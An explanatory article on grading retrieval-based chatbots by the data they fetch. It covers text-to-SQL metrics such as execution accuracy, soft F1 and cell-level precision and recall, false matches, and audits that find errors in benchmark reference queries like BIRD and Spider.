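# Evaluating LLM chatbots by the data they retrieve

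## How a chatbot turns data into an answer, and why its wording is hard to grade

Many chatbots answer a question by first fetching relevant data, such as passages from a document collection, rows from a database, or records from another service. A language model then writes the reply from that data. When the fetched items are documents that go to the model along with the question, the method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The part that fetches is the retriever, the language model is the generator, and everything the retriever returns for one question is the retrieved data. A person grading such a chatbot can look at the reply or at the retrieved data. The reply is a poor guide to what went wrong, and sometimes to whether anything went wrong, even though it is the obvious thing to grade.

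In *StatGPT*, a paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the procedure and the results. The team entered the same prompt ten times in one conversation, once in each of ten separate conversations, and five times in a conversation with a copy of the *Outlook* loaded. ChatGPT was correct 34 percent of the time in the single conversation, 17 percent in the separate ones and 14 percent with the report loaded. These percentages presumably count individual figures, since ten whole tables cannot be 34 percent correct. It is strange that ChatGPT did no better with the report loaded, although that test had only five runs.

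These errors were not visible in the answers themselves. A growth rate for Italy that is off by half a point still looks plausible, and the IMF's summary of the paper calls such figures "dangerously 'reasonable' but incorrect". *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) had already shown a chatbot giving a debt figure of 117.1 when the published numbers were 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The wrong number lies between the two correct ones, so a reader who roughly remembered either would not notice the error.

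Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness ran a similar test in June 2025 for the Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). They asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973, which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives as 4.9, 0.2, −0.9 and −0.4 percent. Microsoft Copilot replied with 5.3, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.1, then got all four right on a second run of the same prompt. Google's search summary began with 9.6 percent, although the correct article was the first search result. Nellis and Furness also found at least two ONS pages with different figures for what looked like the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised two of the quarters. A chatbot could therefore copy an official page accurately and still give the wrong figures.

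A reply may contain a false number because the retriever fetched the wrong page, or because the generator misread the right page or made the number up. Telling these errors apart requires checking the intermediate steps.

### From question to answer

In StatGPT, the IMF's own remedy, the language model translates the user's question into a structured query, a formal request that a statistical agency's computer systems can execute. The agency's system sends back the published number, so the model no longer supplies the figures. That gets rid of invented figures, but the query can still be wrong. Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable, writing about the IMF paper on the site Data Stewards, point out that without good descriptions of what each data series measures, even a well-designed system can return the wrong series, units or time frame.

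A small invented example shows how this happens. A company has six branches, and its database holds their monthly sales in thousands:

| Branch | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 80 | 62 | 55 | 51 | 48 | 30 |
| February | 75 | 60 | 58 | 44 | 52 | 53 |

A user asks which branches sold more than 50 in March. The right answer is A, B, C and D. The chatbot's language model writes a database query with the correct threshold but the wrong month, February. The database runs the query correctly and returns the result set, meaning the matching rows and columns: A with 75, B with 60, C with 58, E with 52 and F with 53. If those rows have no month column, they don't show the mistake. The generator turns them into a sentence: "Branches A, B, C, E and F sold more than 50 thousand in March." That sentence is false, although every figure behind it is real. It would even pass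 a check for groundedness, which is whether the retrieved data supports the answer, if the checker saw only the rows.

Chatbots that retrieve from documents usually cut the texts into passages in advance and convert each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system converts the question in the same way and takes the nearest passages, often combining this with a plain keyword search. *ChatIYP* (Andritsoudis, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that queries a database about Internet infrastructure and can also search it by embeddings. A language model first translates the question into Cypher, a query language for databases that store networks of linked items. When the query fails or returns very little, a search by embeddings fetches descriptions of nearby items. Another model call then reorders the candidates, and the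 generator writes its reply from them.

A grader can later see only as much of this process as the logs record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, defines one widely shared log format in its naming rules, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. In the April 2026 version, the record of an embedding step includes the model's name and, as a recommendation, the number of input tokens (words or pieces of words). The record of a retrieval step must include the operation name and, where one applies, the data source. The text of the search query and the list of retrieved documents are opt-in, with a warning that the query text may contain sensitive information. If the list is included, it needs only an ID and a relevance score for each document.

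With the minimum settings, the log for the branch question would show that the chatbot searched the sales database, but not that it searched for February. To grade retrieved data, a team has to store the question, the query, the retrieved rows or passages, and the reply together. It has to save the rows or passages as they were when retrieved, because databases change. Some chatbots also show part of this record to the user. ChatIYP displays its Cypher query next to the answer, and in the branch example, seeing the query would have let an attentive user catch the error.

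### Scoring the words

The traditional way to grade a reply automatically is to measure how closely its words match a reference answer known to be correct. Three such measures are common.

- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, looks at runs of consecutive words in the reply and computes the share that also occur in the reference answer. It marks down replies that are too short.
- ROUGE leans the other way, towards how much of the reference answer reappears in the reply. Its variant ROUGE-L, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) defines it, takes the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer.
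- BERTScore drops the need for exact matches. The formula in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) pairs each word of the reply with the most similar word of the reference answer, judged by their embeddings, and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the other direction and combines the two averages.

The reference answer to the branch question, "Branches A, B, C and D sold more than 50 thousand in March", has 13 words. The chatbot's false sentence shares 12 of them in the same order, so its ROUGE-L is 12/13, or 0.92. The reply "It was A, B, C and D" is correct but would score 5/13, or 0.38. Only a few of the reference's words identify the branches, and ROUGE-L gives them no more weight than "thousand".

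Andritsoudis and colleagues ran into this when they tested ChatIYP on CypherEval, a set of more than 300 questions, each paired with a database query known to answer it correctly (a reference query, often called a "gold query"). For each question, they ran the reference query, had the language model GPT-3.5 write a reference answer from the result, and compared ChatIYP's reply with that answer. BLEU gave correct replies lower scores for small differences in phrasing. ROUGE handled rewording better but tracked factual accuracy poorly. BERTScore gave nearly every reply a high score, so it did little to separate good replies from bad ones.

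Andritsoudis and colleagues settled on G-Eval, in which GPT-4 reads each reply and grades its factuality, relevance and informativeness. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge. Its scores fell into two clear clumps, and they say that this aligns closely with human judgment, but they give no figure for the agreement. The split does not prove that the higher-scoring replies are correct.

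The test set-up oddly discarded a lot of information. The testers had the correct database rows for every question, but they turned those rows into prose to compare with ChatIYP's prose answers. Wherever ChatIYP had also run a query, they could have compared the two sets of rows without having to judge the wording.

Correct answers can score low on metrics that compare wording. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Reading Between the Chapters*, collected two independent reference answers for each of 1,853 questions about novels and stories. The two references, both graded correct, score only 0.20 against each other on ROUGE-L. Their chatbot's answers score 0.16, so the metric barely separates a correct answer from an average one. In *From Table to Cell* (2026), an LLM judge accepted 81 of 185 answers to questions about tables (43.8 percent) even though they scored below 0.05 on BLEU.

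Applying a wording metric to the retrieved data itself does not solve the problem. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) scored 1,917 pairs of database results with BLEU and with a stricter measure that compares the results as sets. Each pair was one chatbot result and one correct result, written out as text. BLEU was higher on 65.9 percent of pairs and lower on 3.1 percent, and it averaged 0.392 against 0.229 for the set measure. BLEU tends to be higher because a wrong row often shares some text with a right one. In the branch example, "A, 75" and "A, 80" share half their content, but the shared half contains no sales information.

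### Marking items by hand

People who build search engines have long graded the fetched items instead of any text written from them. They traditionally use manual relevance labels, in which a person marks whether an item is relevant to a question. With enough labels, a program can grade any retriever by looking up the labels for the items it fetched.

Retrieval is hard to grade because there are so many pairs of requests and items to label. In *SUQL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot covering 1,828 restaurants and tested it on 162 search requests. Even for this tiny collection, labelling every restaurant for every request would have taken 296,136 judgments, many of which require reading customer reviews. Label collections therefore cover only some of the pairs, typically the items that a few existing systems ranked near the top, and graders usually treat everything unlabelled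 as irrelevant. A new retriever that finds a good but unlabelled passage loses points for it, and this happens more often the more the retriever differs from the systems that supplied the candidates.

Liu and colleagues avoided the full labelling job by checking by hand only the restaurants their chatbot returned. The chatbot translated each request into SUQL, an extension of the database language SQL that can also query free text, so one query could search for an Italian restaurant with a romantic atmosphere. Each query returned at most three restaurants. Of the restaurants returned, 93.8 percent met all the user's requirements for single questions, and 90.3 percent did for requests made during a conversation. A baseline that converted the database to text and searched it by embeddings reached 57.0 and 63.4 percent, respectively, with one result per request.

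This method grades the data the chatbot retrieves, and in 2023 it required human graders. Checking only the returned restaurants cannot reveal those the chatbot missed. The chatbot returned nothing for 21 of the 100 single questions and 8 of the 62 conversational requests, and the percentages above exclude these cases. Liu and colleagues checked these separately and found that only 7 and 2 of them, respectively, truly had no match. In the other 20, the chatbot had missed at least one suitable restaurant. If it returned one suitable restaurant but missed five others, the test did not record the omission.

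### The basic scores

Precision is the share of fetched items that are correct, which Liu and colleagues measured as "turn accuracy". Recall is the share of correct items that the system fetched. In the branch example, counting names only, the chatbot fetched five branches and three of them (A, B and C) are correct, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60. There were four correct branches in total, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75.

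F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a good F1 by fetching the whole database to reach perfect recall.

These scores don't account for order, which matters when a retriever returns a ranked list of passages. The usual score for ranked lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It divides each passage's relevance grade by the base-2 logarithm of (its position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the total by the total for the best possible ordering. A relevant passage in first place counts in full, and one in third place counts half. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

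Rank correlation compares two metrics by how similarly they rank the same systems. Suppose a metric based on human labels and a cheaper substitute each rank the same four chatbots. Kendall's tau, the most common version of rank correlation, is the number of pairs of chatbots that the metrics put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four chatbots make six pairs, so one disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Researchers use tau to find out whether the cheaper metric would have picked the same winner as the human labels.

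### What can stand in for the label

Computing precision and recall requires a way to tell which items are correct. If nobody has labelled the items, there are four main alternatives.

With a database, the correct answer can be defined by a reference query. The grader runs the reference query and the chatbot's query and compares the two result sets. The share of questions on which they match is the chatbot's execution accuracy. People don't have to mark rows, but somebody who knows the database still has to write each reference query correctly. For the branch question, that person writes one line of code and decides whether "sold" includes goods that customers later returned.

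With documents, a reference answer can do a similar job, because a program can look for it in the retrieved passages. People have to write these answers too, and they are less dependable than they look. Liu and colleagues also tested their method on HybridQA, a public set of questions with one accepted answer each, and reread 72 of the answers marked wrong. In 37.5 percent of these cases, the answer was right but in a different format, such as a town with or without its state. In another 23.6 percent, the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. They estimate that the true accuracy may be as high as 84.2 percent, compared with the official 59.3 percent.

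Language models can now do much of the writing. In a study by Sumit and colleagues, one model wrote the questions, two wrote the reference answers and another graded them, though the team still reviewed the wording of 254 questions. Each question also came with a list of the chapters needed to answer it, so a program could compute recall without further labels. On a sample of 1,119 questions, 36 percent of the answers that an LLM judge flagged as wrong came from searches that had fetched none of the required chapters, which comparing the wording of answers would not have revealed.

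An LLM judge can also replace the label by reading the question and a retrieved item and deciding whether the item is relevant. This requires no reference, but the judge's decisions need to be checked against human judgments because LLM judges have biases. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, the judge accepted 74.6 percent of results as at least partly correct, while a human accepted 65.6 percent.

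The last candidate is the generator's success. The grader gives the generator a passage and credits the passage if the generator answers correctly. Nobody has to judge the passage directly, but someone or something still has to judge the answer, and most graders do this by comparing it with a reference answer.

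## Comparing the rows a chatbot fetched with those of a reference query

With a reference query for each question, a grader can compute execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the chatbot's query returns the same result set. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of systems that translate questions into SQL, write it like this:

EX = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[f(Q̂ᵢ, Dᵢ) = f(Qᵢ, Dᵢ)]

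N is the number of questions, Dᵢ is the database that question i is about, Qᵢ is the reference query and Q̂ᵢ is the chatbot's query. f(Q, D) is the result of running query Q on database D. The 1 with square brackets equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false.

The formula does not define when two results are equal. Two results can hold the same information with different column names, in a different order, or with some rows repeated. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shared grading program, partly because existing ones treat columns, row order and empty results differently. Execution accuracy can therefore measure different things in different papers.

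### From two results to a 0 or a 1

A typical comparison goes like this:

1. Run both queries on the same copy of the database. If the chatbot's query crashes or times out, the score is 0.
2. Pair the columns of one result with the columns of the other.
3. Compare the rows, either as sets, which ignore repeated rows, or as multisets, which count them.
4. Compare the order of the rows, if the question asked for an order.
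5. Return 1 if everything matched, and 0 otherwise.

Column names don't help much in pairing the chatbot's columns with the reference's, because the chatbot may call a column "total" that the reference calls "sales". The grading script for Spider, a popular public test set, parses the query to find which database column each result column came from. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that this fails on many complex queries, so their program compares the results directly. The benchmark *ABISS* (2026) pairs columns by content. Each reference column must have the same values as a separate column in the chatbot's result, and the text "42" counts as equal to the number 42.

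Comparing rows as multisets, which count repeated rows, instead of as sets can lower a chatbot's score by several percentage points. The script for BIRD, a public collection of more than 12,000 questions about 95 databases, compares sets, while one of Spider's evaluators compares multisets. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *ModularSQL*, graded the same answers to 1,532 BIRD questions both ways. When repeated rows counted, the scores of three open models fell by 5.8 to 6.8 percentage points (Gemma-3-27B went from 70.5 to 63.7 percent), and the score of a system built on GPT-4 fell by 5.2 points.

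Suppose the sales table has one row per product, and the chatbot's query returns branch A eleven times. A set comparison ignores the duplicates and gives this result a perfect score. A generator that has to name the branches will probably still answer correctly, but one that has to count them may count the duplicates too. Zhou and Lin propose the multiset comparison as an extra check and keep the set comparison as the main score. Reporting both takes almost no extra computation, since the grader has already run the queries.

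*UniQL* (2026) compares the results as multisets. It matches each row the chatbot returned with an equal row in the reference result and crosses that reference row off. The answer is correct only if every returned row has a match and no reference rows remain.

It is less clear how BIRD's script treats column order. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025), the script ignores it. But the line of code that Zhou and Lin quote compares sets of whole rows, so (B, 62) would not match (62, B). Running the script on a correct answer with two columns swapped would show whether their order matters.

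Row order is easier to compare. A database can return rows in any order unless the query contains an ORDER BY instruction. So *PolySQL* (2026) compares the results row by row in the order returned if the reference query has such an instruction, and otherwise sorts both results the same way first. *ABISS* also accepts tied rows in any order, such as those for two branches that sold the same amount. Both use the reference query, not the question, to decide whether order matters, so if the person who wrote the reference sorted the rows only for tidiness, a chatbot that didn't sort them loses the point.

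For the branch question, the reference query returns A, B, C and D, and the chatbot returns A, B, C, E and F. Execution accuracy is 0. It would also be 0 if the chatbot had missed only branch D or had returned unrelated rows, such as a list of delivery vans.

### Ignoring differences that don't matter

Some of these zeros are unfair. If the reference query returns the branch names and the chatbot returns the right names along with their sales, most users would be happy, but a strict comparison gives the answer a zero.

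Martín-Abellán and Kröll (2026), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data*, measured how much the rules for matching columns matter for a chatbot that answers questions about electricity meters. Their strict score requires the same columns in the same order, and their partial score accepts any order. Their relaxed score ignores column names and accepts extra columns. The grader tries every selection and ordering of the chatbot's columns to find one that reproduces the reference. The number of rows still has to match.

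They ran 49 questions five times each. With a large Qwen 3.5 model and a single agent, the strict score was 36.7 percent. Ignoring column order (the partial score) raised it only to 37.1 percent, while also accepting extra columns (the relaxed score) raised it to 54.7 percent. A version with several agents and a knowledge base had the highest strict score, 38.0 percent, but the single agent had the highest relaxed score, 54.7 percent to 54.3. I would not choose a system based on that 0.4-point difference, which is one answer out of 245.

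Whether extra columns are harmless depends on who reads the result. Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, assume an experienced user, who can delete a column in seconds. They accept extra columns but reject any result with missing columns or the wrong number of rows. They then multiply the score by column precision, |S ∩ Ŝ| / |Ŝ|, where S is the set of reference columns and Ŝ is the set of columns the chatbot returned. If a chatbot returns names and sales when the reference has only names, its column precision is 1/2. Their full score, VES*, also multiplies by the running time of the reference query divided by the total time the chatbot took. Because VES* mixes data quality with speed, column precision is more useful for grading retrieved data.

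*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) uses the loosest rule. Its lenient score compares only the multiset of cell values, ignoring which row or column each value is in. That makes sense for statistics, where one query may return years as rows and another as columns. But the rule would also accept a table that swaps the sales of branches A and B, because the cell values are the same. Looser rules generally accept more accidental matches.

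Another way to avoid unfair zeros is to write several reference queries. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a request for a list of customers could correctly return IDs, names or both. Their program compares the chatbot's result with every reference and keeps the best score. For the branch question, one reference could subtract returned goods and another could leave them in.

None of this helps the chatbot in the branch example. It returned five rows instead of four, so it still gets 0.

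### Partial credit

*LLM-Driven Data Generation and a Novel Soft Metric for Evaluating Text-to-SQL* (Sutanto, Kenrick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that fetches the first four rows of a table when the reference query fetches the first five. Execution accuracy is 0, although a language model could write a decent answer from four rows. The paper instead proposes Soft Execution F1, which compares the results column by column.

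For each pair of one chatbot column and one reference column, precision is the share of values in the chatbot column that also occur in the reference column. Recall is the share of values in the reference column that also occur in the chatbot column. The two combine into an F1 for that pair. Every column then keeps its best F1 against any column on the other side. With C columns in the chatbot's result (numbered c) and G in the reference (numbered g), the final score is the F1 of these two values:

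precision = (1/C) × Σ over c of the best F1 for column c

recall = (1/G) × Σ over g of the best F1 for column g

In the four-rows-out-of-five case, each column has precision 1 and recall 4/5, so the score is 0.89 if no value repeats.

Sutanto and colleagues compared fetched rows with reference rows on 1,079 questions about aircraft maintenance, which a language model had written along with the reference queries. They tested four open models, with and without examples in the prompt. Execution accuracy was between 18 and 24 percent, and soft F1 was between 69 and 82. Mistral without examples scored higher than Phi-4 with examples on execution accuracy (20.1 against 19.4 percent) but lower on soft F1 (73.9 against 78.6). In one case, Phi-4 found the right repair shop but left out its number of tickets, and its soft F1 was about 67. The models had lower execution accuracy on the easy questions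 than on the hardest ones (18.9 against 30.2 percent), but their soft F1 was higher on the easy questions, as expected (84.8 against 72.4).

Part of this gap probably comes from an unusually strict version of execution accuracy, which requires the values in each column to be in the same order as in the reference, even if the question didn't specify an order. Soft F1 would look less lenient compared with a more ordinary version.

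Soft F1 also doesn't check whether the values in a row belong together. If the chatbot returned the four correct branches and the four correct sales figures but attached every figure to the wrong branch, it would still score 1. Sutanto and colleagues acknowledge that the metric also ignores row order and works poorly on columns with few distinct values. A yes/no column, for example, usually contains both values, so it will match almost any other yes/no column.

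An older metric has nearly the same name. BIRD added a Soft-F1 in June 2024, and *BAPPA* (2025) describes a metric of that name that compares corresponding rows. It counts the values that match, the values only the chatbot returned and the values only the reference returned, and computes precision and recall from those counts. With the shuffled sales figures, half the values in each row would match, so this version gives 0.5 where the other gives 1. A reported soft F1 is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

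### Counting cells

*SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) counts matched cells, where a cell is a single value in the table. Execution precision (EXP) is the number of matched cells divided by the number of cells the chatbot returned, and execution recall (EXR) is the same number divided by the number of cells in the reference result. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

Comparing the two sets of rows requires three choices. The grader can pair columns by exact name, by the similarity of their names and contents, or not at all. It can give credit only for rows that match completely, or also for partial matches. To give partial credit, it first removes the complete matches, then repeatedly pairs the two most similar remaining rows, one from each set, and counts the cells they share. Finally, it can count extra columns against the chatbot or ignore them.

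Suppose both queries in the branch example return the sales figures as well as the names. The chatbot's result has 5 × 2 = 10 cells and the reference has 4 × 2 = 8. The chatbot used February's figures, so no complete row matches. For example, it has (A, 75) where the reference has (A, 80). If partly matching rows get credit, only the three names A, B and C match. Precision is 3/10, recall is 3/8 and F1 is 0.33. The column-by-column soft F1 is also 0.33, the average of 0.67 for the name column and 0 for the sales column.

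An evaluator could also grade the answer by names alone, even when it includes the sales figures. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) does something similar for an astronomical catalogue, with one precision and recall for the row identifiers and another for the columns. It counts the columns as perfect if none is missing, but the rows as perfect only if none is missing and none is extra. By that method, the branch chatbot has the right columns and the wrong rows, which describes its error fairly well.

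| What the grader compares | F1 or score, names only returned | F1 or score, names and sales returned |
|---|---|---|
| The whole result (execution accuracy) | 0 | 0 |
| Complete rows | 0.67 | 0 |
| Single cells | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Branch names only | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The chatbot made the same mistake each time, so the scores differ only because of the unit of comparison. Grading by name is reasonable if users only want to know which branches to visit. If the reply will quote the sales, the 0 for complete rows is more accurate, because every figure quoted would be wrong. Even the 0.67 is partly luck, since the chatbot looked up the wrong month and A, B and C match the reference only because they sold more than 50 in both months.

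To test whether their scores can be used to identify the kind of error in a query, Malekpour and colleagues took reference queries from BIRD and broke each one in a single known way. Execution accuracy was 0 for all the broken queries. When they raised the limit on the number of rows, precision fell by 76 points and recall stayed the same. When they lowered the limit, recall fell by 61 points and precision by only 4. Dropping a column lowered recall by 43 points and did not change precision.

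Removing the whole filter from a query lowered recall by 54 points, even though the unfiltered results should still include all the right rows. This is likely because many of the queries return a count or an average. A single number is either right or wrong, so partial credit is of little use for such questions.

Malekpour and colleagues then looked at the 410 questions, out of 1,534, that three well-known systems had all failed, so that each scored 0 on execution accuracy. With exact column names and complete rows, CHESS recovered 19.7 percent of the reference cells, DIN-SQL 21.1 percent and MAC-SQL 16.1 percent. CHESS and DIN-SQL have the same F1 (18.4), and when columns are paired by similarity, DIN-SQL is ahead, 17.2 to 15.1. So although CHESS answers more questions correctly overall, its failures are no closer to the right answer than DIN-SQL's. Malekpour and colleagues nevertheless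 conclude that the ranking is the same as on execution accuracy, with CHESS first.

One of the shared failures was on a question that asked for the names and street addresses of certain schools. MAC-SQL found every school but added the city and postcode, so its answer had a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. A relaxed comparison would have counted this answer as correct.

### Checking the query before it runs

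Sometimes the grader can't run the queries, but it can still compare the tables and columns they use. Chen, Bundele and colleagues (2025) did this in *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* for a LinkedIn chatbot that writes database queries for employees, because its developers had no access to the underlying data. They collected 133 questions from experts in ten product areas, and 60 percent of the questions had more than one valid answer, often because different tables held the same information. For each question, they took the reference query whose tables overlapped most with the chatbot's and computed the share of that query's tables and columns that the chatbot had used. This share, called recall, was 78 percent for tables and 56 percent for columns.

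Those numbers help show which part of a chatbot to improve, but better recall doesn't always mean better queries. A simple version without the steps that rank tables and repair queries had a table recall of 67 percent, and 46 percent of its answers were scored as correct or nearly correct. The full version had a recall of 78 percent, but its share of good answers was only 48 percent. Adding example queries to the information the chatbot could search helped much more, raising table recall from 60 to 76 percent and the share of good answers from 24 to 49 percent. Each of these results comes from a single run, so small differences don't mean much.

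Average recall can also overstate how many questions a chatbot can answer. If every question needs four tables and the chatbot misses one each time, its average recall is 75 percent, but it probably can't answer any of the questions. In *Guided Table Retrieval for Structured Data Search*, Jindal, Pandey and colleagues (2026) also report the share of questions for which the system found every table it needed, which they call perfect recall. They point out that a query with a missing table usually still runs but returns wrong data.

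Their example is the question "Which Indian suppliers are shipping the most to China?" The correct query joins six tables, counting the countries table twice, once for the supplier and once for the customer. The question doesn't mention orders or customers, so a search for similar words is likely to miss those tables.

On the BIRD questions, their system had a recall of 89 percent and a perfect recall of 81 percent. They also report that it found exactly the right tables, with none extra, for 85 percent of questions. The last two figures seem inconsistent, because every exact match is also a case of perfect recall. On BEAVER, a harder test built from real company databases, the system had a recall of only 43 percent, compared with 54 percent for the best earlier methods, but its precision was 70 percent, compared with their 32. The higher precision may not make up for the lower recall if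 one missing table spoils a query and an extra table only makes the prompt longer.

The official statistics benchmark makes a finer check by computing three F1 scores. The first is for the measures a query uses, such as population or income, and the second is for the dimensions that break them down, such as region or year. The third is for observations, the values that the query takes from the source tables.

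In the branch example, the chatbot used the right table, columns, measure (sales) and dimensions (branch and month). Its only mistake was to write February instead of March, so it would get full marks on everything except the observations. Such mistakes are common. When LinkedIn's experts reviewed 124 of the chatbot's answers, they most often reported a wrong filter, in 24 percent of cases. Only 4 percent had tables joined incorrectly.

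## When matching results mislead, and checks that go beyond them

Suppose branch D had sold 54 in February, E 48 and F 47. The chatbot's query for the wrong month would then return A, B, C and D, the same branches the reference query returns for March. Execution accuracy would be 1, although the chatbot made the same mistake as before. This is a false match, which is most likely when the result is small, such as a few names or a single count. If both queries also returned the sales figures, the comparison would reveal the error, because A sold 75 in one month and 80 in the other.

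Matching can count a wrong answer as correct (a false match) or give a correct answer a 0 (a false mismatch). Both errors happen often enough in public test sets to change which system ranks first.

### Matches by accident

Thin test data causes many false matches, as Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming SQL Complexity*. A query that omits the condition "salary above 50,000" passes if every employee it returns from the test database earns more than that. If the database has few rows, many wrong queries return nothing, which counts as a match when the correct query also returns nothing.

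Test data without blank values, which databases store as NULL, can also hide errors. For example, SQL has two common ways to find the branches that are not on a list of closed branches, NOT EXISTS and NOT IN. If the list contains even one blank, NOT EXISTS works as expected but NOT IN returns no rows. Without blanks, both return the same rows, so comparing results doesn't reveal the error. For this reason, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) planted blanks in the *ESQ-Bench* test databases and left no table empty. For each question they also wrote a decoy, a plausible but wrong query that runs without an error. A grader can use decoys to test the data, because if a decoy passes the comparison, a chatbot's wrong query could pass too.

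A stricter check, called a test suite, runs the chatbot's query and the correct one on many databases that have the same tables but different contents. The chatbot gets credit only if the results match on all of them. Say a program fills the branch table with random sales, so that each figure has an even chance of being above 50. For each of the six branches, the wrong-month query then has a 1/2 chance of agreeing with the correct one, so it returns the same branches with probability (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. With two such databases, the chance of matching on both is 1 in 4,096. Purely random values don't work for every question, though. If the user asks about a branch called Northside and no random name is "Northside", both queries return nothing and match, so the program has to include the values that the queries mention.

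Formal equivalence checking searches directly for a database on which two queries return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts from a database whose values are all unknown. It expresses what each query would return as logical conditions, then uses a solver to search for values that make the results differ. In the paper's smallest example, one query selects IDs above 1 and the other selects IDs above 2, so their results differ on a database with a single row whose ID is 2. The program then runs both queries on the database it found to confirm the difference.

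The search covers databases with up to five rows per table, because no program can determine for every pair of queries whether they return the same results on databases of every size. On BIRD, it could handle 94 to 97 percent of the query pairs, and took under four seconds on average when it found a difference. On Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, it could handle only 61 percent of the pairs for one system and 51 percent for another.

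Klopfenstein and colleagues took ten systems' answers to 1,533 BIRD questions and applied the check to those that BIRD's own script had accepted. The systems' accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. CSC-32B fell from first place to third as its accuracy dropped from 71.3 to 58.8 percent. Testing each database found for one system on the other nine lowered accuracy by up to one more point, so reusing these databases as a small test suite is worth the small effort.

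Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the CSC-32B queries that the check had rejected. They found that the reference query was wrong in 64 percent of cases, the chatbot's query was wrong in 26 percent, and the question was ambiguous in 10 percent. If that sample is typical, about 50 of CSC-32B's 1,533 queries, or 3 percent, were wrong but returned matching results by accident.

One question asked for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query excluded only one of the two codes for a normal result, while the chatbot's query correctly excluded both. Both queries returned the same birthday on BIRD's data, so the chatbot's query was marked correct. The formal check found that the queries differed and marked the chatbot's correct query wrong. Stricter comparison with wrong references rejects more correct queries, so it helps to check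 the references first.

### When the reference query is wrong

Several teams have audited the reference queries in public test sets. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI agent examine each example, and people then ruled on everything it flagged. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, checked 200 random BIRD questions by hand, then built a program to estimate the error rate of the whole set. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, checked the questions on BIRD's finance database. For their own use, *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected BIRD's development set, on which most researchers test, and *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) corrected parts of its training set.

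| Audit | What it covered | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | 498 BIRD development questions | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | 121 Spider 2.0 questions | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random BIRD development questions | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | All BIRD and Spider development questions | about 37% and 27% (estimated by program) |
| Liu, Wu and Fang | 106 BIRD finance questions | 22 to 25% |
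| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 412 questions, about 27% |
| *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* | Part of the BIRD training set | 52.1% of reference queries |

The rates differ partly because the auditors counted different things. Jin and Zhu count an example as faulty if the question is ambiguous or the background information supplied with it is wrong. BIRD, for instance, computes a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, which gives one year too many before the birthday. A chatbot could not have known about some of the errors they count. But many reference queries are wrong by any standard. Liu, Wu and Fang found one question about a date in September 1998 whose reference query looks up a day in August 1997, and another that asks for the oldest person but whose query returns the youngest.

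Errors in reference queries are often small technical mistakes. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), two database engineers from hospitals judged 51 of 153 reference queries defective. Nine of the defective queries searched for a text value with the wrong capitalization, and seven compared or sorted numbers that the database stores as text. Because the sample was stratified, the one-third defect rate is not an estimate for any whole test set. Corrections also come slowly. BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found.

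Jin and Zhu measured how such errors affect a ranking. They corrected 48 of 100 BIRD questions and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to joint first, while the former leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.32 between the two rankings. Each question counts for a full percentage point, so some of the change in ranking is probably noise. Jin and Zhu also reworded 19 of the questions, which may have helped some systems more than others.

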